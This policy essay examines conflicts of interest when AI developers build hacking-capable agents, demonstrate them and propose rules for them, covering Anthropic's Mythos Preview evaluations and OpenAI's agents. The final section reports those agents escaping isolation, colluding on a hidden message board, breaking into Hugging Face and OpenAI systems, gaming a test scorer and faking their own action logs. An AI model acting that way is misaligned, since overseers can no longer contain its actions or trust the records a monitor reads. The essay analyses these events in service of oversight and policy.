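# Conflicts of interest when an AI developer builds the most capable agents, proposes their security standards and demonstrates their offensive capabilities

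## The three roles and how they conflict

In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each built AI agents that can break into computer systems, published evidence of that ability, and proposed rules for such agents. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anthropic's evidence covers the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's includes an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked for stricter rules after the attack. Legislators weighing either company's proposal therefore get much of the evidence that the agents are dangerous from the same company that built them and proposed the rules.

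The builder trains agents and sells access to them. Its income depends on customers who want capable agents and on its freedom to keep releasing new ones.

As a standards author, the company proposes security standards, which are requirements, in law or by agreement, on how developers build, test, contain, monitor or release agents. A company cannot enact a law, so authorship here means drafting, publishing and lobbying.

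The demonstrator publishes evidence, from a planned test or an incident, that a model can do something dangerous. The danger here is offensive capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The term applies regardless of who uses the model or why, so it covers a model that finds flaws for a defender to patch as well as one that a criminal rents.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

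The standard vocabulary for conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where companies that sell drugs also pay many of the people who test and prescribe them. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes a definition by the political philosopher Thompson from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993): a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary interest, such as money. In 2009 an Institute of Medicine committee drew on Thompson's work and added the idea of risk to the definition. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the committee's report, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of such undue influence, so a conflict exists whether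 or not anyone's judgement is affected.

For a developer that proposes standards, the primary interest is the public's safety and an accurate account of what its models can do. The secondary interests are revenue, market position and reputation. The committee treats most secondary interests as legitimate and even desirable, and objects only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. It also cites research suggesting that small gifts may sway decisions and that people may not notice the influence on themselves. So the conflict remains even when there is no reason to doubt the sincerity of a developer's staff, as is often the case.

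The National Academies committee argues that outsiders often cannot judge motives or the merits of a decision, though people accused of a conflict tend to ask them to do one or the other. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and those of institutions are even harder to determine than those of individuals. Many of the people affected by a decision cannot assess its merits, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. Assessing merits is probably even harder in AI than in medicine, because when a developer describes a model it has not released, outsiders cannot examine the model unless the developer gives them access.

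The opening chapter of the same report, the National Academies' *Conflict of Interest*, describes critics of this way of thinking, who argue that serious problems are rare, that the rules burden useful collaboration, that a financial tie does not prove bias, and that it would be better to detect bias directly. The committee responds that checking for bias after the fact is often not feasible, though it concedes that the evidence base for conflict-of-interest policies "is not strong". It also calls disclosure of financial ties a critical but limited first step. Disclosure adds little for Anthropic and OpenAI, since it is already well known that they sell the models they describe.

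The National Academies chapter distinguishes conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two primary interests oppose each other. A doctor faces a conflict of obligation when choosing between a patient's confidentiality and the safety of someone the patient might infect. A developer whose model has found an unpatched flaw in widely used software faces one too, because it has a duty to let others check its claim and a duty not to arm attackers. Withholding the details may be a good way to resolve that conflict, but a company would also withhold them if they were unimpressive. An outsider who sees only that the details were withheld cannot tell which explanation is correct.

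### The roles in pairs

A developer that demonstrates its own model's offensive capabilities has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate them. Evidence that a model can break into well-defended systems is also evidence that it is very good at software, which customers and investors pay for. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), an economist's survey of how sellers disclose information, opens with a share offering in which the firm's officers show investors "an impressive demonstration of its new technology". But the developer gains by understating the model's capabilities when a finding of danger would delay a release, restrict who may buy the model or bring in a regulator. A company could exaggerate in a launch announcement and understate in a safety filing in the same month, and a reader who corrects both in the same direction will misjudge one of them.

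A developer that proposes security standards may choose rules it already meets. If it already runs a certain test before each release, a law requiring that test adds work only for rivals that don't. The developer can also leave out rules that would slow its own plans. A match between its proposal and its existing practice is only weak evidence of self-dealing, though, since a company that believes a practice works would both adopt it and recommend it to others. An omission is probably stronger evidence if independent experts want the missing requirement.

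An organization that both demonstrates dangers and writes standards chooses which dangers the rules address. Vivid evidence of hacking produces rules about hacking, and a danger that nobody has demonstrated gets less attention even if it is larger. This can happen even when every demonstration is honest. A university laboratory with nothing to sell would also tend to propose rules about what it studies. But a company that builds the agents has an interest in what the rules require, and it can tilt them in its favor by demonstrating only the dangers whose remedies it finds acceptable.

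When a company holds only two of the three roles, whoever holds the third acts as a check on it. A developer that proposes standards without demonstrating offensive capabilities must argue from evidence that other people gathered, while one that only builds and demonstrates leaves others to decide what rule its evidence supports. A company with all three roles faces neither check. It bases its proposed standard on its own demonstration, so an error in the evidence carries over into the rule. Suppose a proposed law covers any model that scores above some threshold on a hacking test. If the company designed the test and published the only scores, it has effectively decided which models the law covers. If the law also limits who may use models above the threshold, fewer people may be able to check whether the original demonstration was sound.

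### What a listener can infer from an interested speaker

Economists have studied this situation in general terms since the early 1980s. In their models, a "sender" knows something, a "receiver" must act on it, and the two have different preferences. The results depend mostly on whether the sender can lie and what the sender would lose by lying.

Cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send and that the receiver cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a self-interested sender can still convey some information this way, but only coarsely. If a model's true capability is a number between 0 and 100, for example, the sender in equilibrium in effect reveals only which band the number falls in, such as "low" or "high". Under some further assumptions, communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.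 MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) describe the extremes. If sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything, and if their interests are strictly opposed, the message conveys no information. A company's statement that its new model is dangerously good at hacking, with no data attached, is close to cheap talk. It deserves some weight, but not much, because a regulator and a developer share some interests, such as avoiding a catastrophe, and differ on others.

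When disclosures can be verified, the sender can hide information but cannot misstate it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as another example. The buyer knows that the salesman would show anything that helped the sale, so the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing. Suppose that products are graded from one to five, with five the best. The seller of a grade-five product discloses its grade. The buyer then infers that a silent seller has grade four or lower, so the seller of grade four gains by disclosing too. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, until only the seller of the worst grade has no reason to disclose. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best response to it is full disclosure.

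But Milgrom states that his result assumes the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know," and so can tell when something is missing. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A regulator can see that a safety report has no chapter on hacking, but can't see that a team ran forty tests and wrote up six.

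The National Academies committee describes an example from medicine. Drug companies often withheld unfavourable trials of a class of antidepressants in children. As a result, one review of the published studies found the drugs safe and effective, while another that included unpublished data found that the risks outweighed the benefits for all but one of the drugs. The published trials could give the wrong overall picture even if each one was accurate.

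A costly signal persuades because sending it would not be worthwhile for someone whose claim was false. The usual example, which Milgrom takes from the economist Michael Spence, is education. Talented workers get more of it than less talented ones, so employers can infer talent from it. A developer that keeps a model off the market because of its hacking ability gives up revenue, which looks like a costly signal that the developer believes its own claim about that ability. The strength of the signal depends on what the company really gave up. If the model was too expensive to run at scale, or was not ready, the company lost little by holding it back, and a company with an exaggerated claim could have done the same. Admitting an incident raises similar doubts. The admission is credible because it hurts the company, but less so if the victim was going to publish anyway.

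Lying is usually possible but has some downside for the liar. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this case. The sender's private information (its "type") is a number t between 0 and 1, and a sender who claims to be t′ loses utility kC(t′, t). C grows faster as the lie gets bigger, and k sets how much lying hurts overall. When k is zero, the model reduces to cheap talk, and as k grows without limit, behaviour approaches truth-telling. The loss might come from random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying data, or a dislike of lying.

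In between, nearly every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claim, so she is not systematically fooled. But she would discount a truthful claim too, so a sender who told the truth would be underrated. She can still tell senders with low values apart, while those near the top cluster on the strongest available claims. If the same holds for AI, announcements would be least useful for telling apart the most capable models, which are the ones the rules are mainly about. Kartik's real-world example is stock analysts, who tend to publish inflated recommendations of a stock when their firm has an underwriting relationship with it.

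In Kartik's model, the receiver can correct for exaggeration because she knows which way the sender is biased. That assumption fails for a developer that sometimes wants to look dangerous and sometimes safe. The receiver first has to work out which audience the claim was for and what the developer stood to gain from it at the time.

Rivalry between developers could only partly fix this problem. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) tests the common belief that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issue and the parties' interests, one party may be enough to bring them out. Otherwise, competition generally isn't enough, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Anthropic and OpenAI compete hard for customers, but their interests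 seem fairly close on whether rules should suit large, well-funded developers.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose developers have 10,000 opportunities to claim a new hacking capability, and the capability is real in 30% of them. A developer announces a real capability with probability 0.95. If the capability is not real, for example because the test was flawed or the results were read wishfully, the developer still announces it with probability 0.6.

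An announcement follows in 2,850 of the 3,000 cases where the capability is real and in 4,200 of the 7,000 where it is not. Announcements are therefore right 2,850 times out of 7,050, so hearing one raises the listener's estimate from 30% to about 40%. Silence would have changed her estimate much more, lowering it to about 5%, because only 150 of the 2,950 silent cases involve a real capability.

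Now suppose an independent tester, whom the developer neither controls nor rewards for its findings, examines each announced claim. The test passes 90% of real claims and 10% of false ones, so 2,565 real claims and 420 false ones pass. Belief in a claim that passes rises to about 86%, and belief in one that fails drops to about 7%.

A test raises a listener's confidence in a claim because true claims pass more often than false ones. A developer can narrow that gap without altering any test. Suppose it commissions three testers whose errors are unrelated and publishes if any one of them passes the claim. A false claim then passes with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and a true claim almost always passes. A listener who knows this should be about 71% confident in the published result, while one who thinks there was only one test will be overconfident at 86%. So it matters who decides which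 results are published, as well as whether the testers are honest.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumed 0.6 chance that a developer announces a capability that isn't real. If that chance were 0.1, the announcement alone would bring belief to about 80%, and the outside test would matter much less. Nobody knows the true figure for frontier developers, so it makes sense to look at how past claims held up.

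### Capture, and why a self-serving proposal can still be right

Apart from whether to believe the claim, the rule raises the worry of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Economists usually trace the idea to a 1971 article by George Stigler, who argued that "as a rule" industries acquire regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He also overstated his case. An essay in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and regulation, lists this as the first of five weaknesses and singles out the words "as a rule".

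The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder view that fits AI better. He accepts that a regulation may improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition, according to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the Conversable Economist blog about his reading of Stigler. American rules that require proof that new drugs are safe and effective impose costs that large firms can bear far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of compliance drove many smaller banks out of the market. Small firms are hurt more mostly because fixed costs take a larger share of their revenue. To use invented figures again, a testing regime that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $40 million.

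In 1983 Bruce Yandle, another economist, described the politics of such rules as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold alcohol illegally and profited when the legal shops were closed. The Baptists' moral case gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Yandle had two separate groups in mind, but a single frontier developer may have both motives, with researchers who sincerely fear what agents could do and sales staff who would be glad to see fewer competitors.

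But the bootleggers' profits are no evidence about whether Sunday drinking does harm. Likewise, a developer's proposal might be both self-serving and correct. The company that built the agents probably knows more about how they fail than anyone outside. It may want strict rules because a rival's accident would damage the whole industry, in which case its interest matches the public's. And a rule that favours large firms may be justified if small firms could build something equally dangerous. These possibilities don't show that the proposal is right, so somebody has to check it on its merits, using evidence from outside the company.

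In each case, whether the developer's claim about its agents was true is therefore a separate question from whether the rule it proposed favours the developer. A regulator who confirms that an agent can do everything its maker claimed has learned how serious the danger is, but still has to ask why the proposed threshold sits where it does and who can afford to comply.

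## Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the outside tests of its hacking ability

On April 7, 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available because of what the model could do to other people's software. The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), also promised recommendations on how security practices should change, possibly including standards for regulated industries, which put the company in all three roles at once. (Its proposal for federal law, the Advanced AI Framework, is a separate document.)

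A misconfigured content management system had already exposed a draft post containing the warning. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's prediction that coming models would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic said that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use and that the software's own developers don't know about. Many were critical, and they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also said that the model worked without human steering to find nearly all of them and to build many of the related exploits, which are working ways to use the flaws.

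The announcement gave three examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a machine. Anthropic said that all three projects had since fixed the flaws. All three are open source, so outsiders can read the patches, which are decent evidence that the flaws were real. But the patches don't show whether the model worked alone or how many other targets it failed on.

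For many flaws that were still unpatched, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the documents describing the flaws. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. Readers can also count the hashes whose documents Anthropic never releases, which partly addresses the problem of Milgrom's salesman, who shows only his favourable data. Until a document is released, though, readers cannot tell from its hash how serious the flaw is.

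### Project Glasswing and its commercial side

Anthropic offered the model to a group it called Project Glasswing, for defensive work only, instead of releasing it generally. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days.

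Several partners profit when Anthropic does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, and in November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and worried customers are more likely to buy them. These interests don't make the partners' reports false, but praise from Amazon Web Services deserves less weight than the same praise from a company with no stake.

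The decision to withhold the model is a less costly signal than the $100 million in credits suggests. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public but kept some of the world's largest companies as future paying customers, and the credits, valued at list price, probably cost it much less than $100 million to provide.

Partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic later loosened them so that partners could share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had originally asked for the agreements, and the company adapted them as the programme matured. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected in a letter to any contract that stops a company from warning others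 about urgent cyber risks. The agreements also mattered for the credibility of Anthropic's claims, because they may have discouraged the people best placed to dispute those claims from doing so publicly.

### The British government's simulated attacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, sells no products but depends on developers for early access to their models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's first results on the model. In one set of tests, models had to break into self-contained systems and retrieve hidden "flags". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

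A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", another simulation, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computing parts, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial systems.

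These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test also did not check Anthropic's most striking claim, because moving through a network where testers have planted weaknesses is a different task from finding unknown flaws in OpenBSD.

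In May the institute published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three completions of "The Last Ones" to six could easily be chance, but the first completion of "Cooling Tower" also suggests improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in the April report.

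Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organization that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that Glasswing participants received on April 7. Some early comparisons used the weaker version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and readers reasonably concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. An outside test measures only the version that the developer provides, and here the first published government result understated the capabilities of the version that partners already had.

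### Firefox and curl

The most concrete evidence of Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and worked with Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called this "an extraordinary number".

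People who checked Mozilla's public security advisories got different totals. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the advisories bundle internally discovered bugs together. The three bundles for Firefox 150 total 316 because they include bugs that Mozilla found by other means. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs. These included the 271 attributed to Mythos Preview, 41 reported by outsiders and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. It found roughly a third of those 111 with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques. The advisories make the figure of 271 plausible, but the attribution to Mythos Preview rests on Mozilla's own records.

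Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It generally assumes that certain kinds of crash could be exploitable with enough effort, rather than trying to build a working attack, so a high rating does not mean that anyone has built one. Attackers usually need to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of defence, and Mozilla's logs recorded the model repeatedly failing to get through one of those layers.

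Mozilla fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148 after scanning with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic cites the more than tenfold increase with Mythos Preview as evidence of the new model's ability. But Mozilla credits both better models and a much better harness. A harness is the software that directs a model, lets it run tests and filters out false reports. Mozilla built its own after Anthropic's first batch of reports in February, and was already finding many previously unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 before it switched models. Separating the two effects would require running both models in the same harness on the same code with the same budget.

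Still, Mozilla's evidence is stronger than a testimonial. Over 100 people contributed code to the security effort, which suggests the bugs were real. Mozilla judged the model as capable as the best human researchers, but said an elite human could have found every bug it had seen.

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations, were less impressed. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, mentions the result in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and describes it in detail in an earlier blog post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. He had accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but after he had waited weeks, someone who already had the model ran the scan for him.

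The resulting report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team confirmed only one, of low severity. Three of the others were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not security flaws, almost none of them false positives. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen for published vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing".

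He also conceded that earlier tools had already found the easy bugs, and that the model might do better on other code. That seems right, because curl is probably among the hardest places to find anything new. A third party also scanned it just once, while Mozilla used a pipeline it had built for Firefox. The curl result is good evidence that Mythos Preview added little to earlier tools on one very clean codebase, but weak evidence of how it performs on ordinary software.

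### The count of ten thousand

The largest counts are harder to check. In May, Anthropic announced that Project Glasswing had helped uncover more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic gave more detail on its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview estimated that it had found 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

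Anthropic had outsiders assess part of that list. Six independent security firms, and in a small number of cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 of these (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. So about one in ten was a false alarm, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated. (The Hacker News gives 1,726 real flaws, but only 1,587 fits Anthropic's percentage.)

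If the rest of the list were similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical. The true number would be lower if the reviewers began with the most promising reports, but it would still be large after a heavy discount. The review is useful because it produced an error rate that is unflattering to the model. It doesn't cover what the partners found in their own private code, where outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

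### How much of the ability was new

Mythos Preview found real flaws in Firefox, but this doesn't show that only it could have found them. Epoch AI treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, and reaches a different conclusion about each.

On exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The index isn't fully independent because some of its scores come from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the large gains on AISI's simulations support its findings. Exploit development was also Anthropic's greatest concern. Its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, describe it as one of the primary reasons for the restricted rollout.

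The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities across 21 notable organizations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But up to $100 million of credits pays for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a startup whose AI tools curl had used, claims even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. AISLE has its own commercial interest, and recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large codebase. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it produces fewer false positives and better judges which flaws matter.

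### Danger as advertising

Critics argue that the warning was also an advertisement, and the announcement supports their argument. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning, and reported on the same page that it scored higher than any other model yet developed on a variety of coding tasks. Much of the evidence for the warning was also vague in April because Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws without helping attackers.

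OpenAI set a precedent when it initially held back its model GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous. The large-scale harms it had warned about did not appear after the release. A developer that gives such a warning gets attention immediately, and if the harm never comes, it can credit its own caution.

In Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), an unnamed industry figure taking part in Glasswing called some of Anthropic's public statements exaggerated and denied that one could simply order the model to hack into critical systems. He said the model codes better than its predecessors. He also feared that Glasswing would become a voluntary standard for the whole sector and put firms that followed it at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. His account deserves some weight because he used the model, but nobody can check his evidence or his employer's interests. AISI's results count partly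 against him, since the model took over whole simulated networks on its own, but those networks were undefended.

Anthropic replied that patches for the flaws a new model can find lag behind the model's release, and that Glasswing gives developers time to fix them. The patching figures support this. By the May update, developers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*. Stenberg, though sceptical about Mythos, describes a similar bottleneck. Curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the 2025 rate, and he was spending nearly all his time on them.

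But those reports mostly came from researchers using other AI tools, so holding back Mythos Preview did not slow them. The head start was also short, because by mid-June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a more restricted relative of the model. The US government then suspended foreign access to Fable 5 for a few weeks.

Anthropic's warning about the model's danger can be both marketing and true. Epoch AI concludes that the capabilities are not just hype and would, if widely available, force defenders to patch much faster, which seems like the best reading of the evidence. The critics are right that Anthropic benefited from the warning and that its April evidence was thin. Later outside work supports much of what Anthropic said about exploits, but less of what it implied about discovering vulnerabilities.

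### Who got protected first

Even if the danger was real, Anthropic chose who would get the defence. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) call its decision to warn others laudable, but point out that the group included no AI accountability organization, labour union or other civil society body. They argue that the partners stand to gain from unchecked AI development. A defender of Anthropic could answer that finding bugs is technical work, and that patching Windows or Linux protects every user, including those outside Glasswing. That answer works for widely shared software in general, but it is less convincing for curl, which is among the most widely shared software and whose maintainer waited weeks for access that never came.

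Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, argues that the arrangement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law that prohibits agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade. She is concerned that more than 40 powerful companies would privately exchange technical data and best practices. The Department of Justice holds that exchanging information can be a violation even without price-fixing. She is also concerned about a collective refusal to deal, because members can secure their products before their competitors can. When similar models become public, the competitors' products will be easier to attack. Her examples of such competitors are Google's many smaller rivals and the security firms outside the group that compete with CrowdStrike.

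The refusal-to-deal argument depends on who chose the members. Section 1 covers agreements, and a company that chooses its own customers is generally acting alone. The argument is therefore weak if Anthropic picked the members by itself, but much stronger if the partners had a say in keeping rivals out. Mozilla's access also slightly weakens the argument, since Firefox competes with Google's browser. Sharing reports of security flaws is less worrying than sharing prices or production plans, and the looser confidentiality rules reduce the advantage of membership. Singh presents these issues as risks that call for oversight.

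She proposes a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice gives its view of a planned collaboration before enforcement becomes an issue. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic for joint work on medical supplies. A review could limit what members exchange, how long the exclusivity lasts and what they may use the model for. It could also examine whether security concerns justify restricting access. Antitrust lawyers would need technical help with that, but the same outside reviewer would then assess both Anthropic's demonstration and its access rule.

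OpenAI took the opposite position on access. In late April, Hadas Gold reported for CNN in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels of government* that the company had opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices, which would get versions of its models with fewer guardrails. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that the company should not be among "the sole determinants" of who gets its tools, and that defence should not be reserved for the Fortune 50.

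This is a partly fair objection to Glasswing's list of partners, but OpenAI was no more disinterested than Anthropic. Wider access means more customers, and a company whose model was closer to the existing trend had less reason to describe the new capabilities as exceptional. OpenAI's approach also still required someone to verify and approve applicants. By October the two approaches looked fairly similar. Anthropic opened an expanded verification programme with three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. In April it had suggested that an independent body might be ideal for such work in the medium term, but in October security professionals were still applying to Anthropic.

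### What still rests on Anthropic's word

AISI verified that Mythos Preview can carry out long attacks on undefended networks without help. Mozilla confirmed that the model found a large number of real flaws in a major browser, and the six security firms confirmed over a thousand serious ones in open-source code. Curl's maintainers corrected the model's findings about their software. Epoch AI's index points to a large advance in building exploits, but it is based partly on the developers' own scores.

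Outsiders have much less evidence for the claim that nearly all the flaws the model found were found without human steering. Checking it would require the full logs of the searches, including the failed ones. Outsiders also have much less evidence about the roughly 4,450 highly rated open-source flaws that reviewers had not assessed by May, and none of them has shown that the model could break into a well-defended organization. Anthropic withheld the model because it predicted that a general release in April would cause serious harm. Tests of the model alone can't settle whether that prediction was right, because the harm also depends on how quickly other people patch their software and what attackers could already do with rival models.

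## OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI asks for stricter rules

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in was OpenAI's most persuasive evidence of its agents' offensive capabilities, but OpenAI had much less choice about this evidence than Anthropic, which decided what to publish about Mythos Preview and when. On August 21, about six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to tighten an AI safety law that it had supported only after the governor signed it.

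### What happened in July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. It had also left off many of the safeguards it uses on its public models, to measure the most the agents could do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its technical report, traces the incident back to May. During a training run on May 12, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know about the messages or what they meant. They tightened security and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the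 messages. Testing then resumed.

By July 8 the agents were in contact again, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Over the next few days they ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before an OpenAI security alert prompted the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

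OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and released further details in stages. OpenAI (2026) at first called one of the models involved "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was an internal research prototype never intended for the public. The July 21 account also left out the activity in May and June, which OpenAI described at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. The company published a 37-page report on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

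### What the outside reviewers could see

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a separate review on the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The reviewers took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of a model for the analysis.

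They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At its height 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly took part. The agents realised the attack was outside their task. They joined mainly because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help other agents.

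The reviewers also corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motive. On July 21 OpenAI had said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) repeated this a week later. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had a way to produce the answers. They were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off cheating as honest work. Some developed ways to fake the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes the reviewers noticed were small, obvious tests, but requiring developers to monitor agents won't help much if the agents can alter what the monitor reads.

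The reviewers had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data, and they revised the report substantially as a result. During the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. By the end they had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. They couldn't question the main model and had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it misled them.

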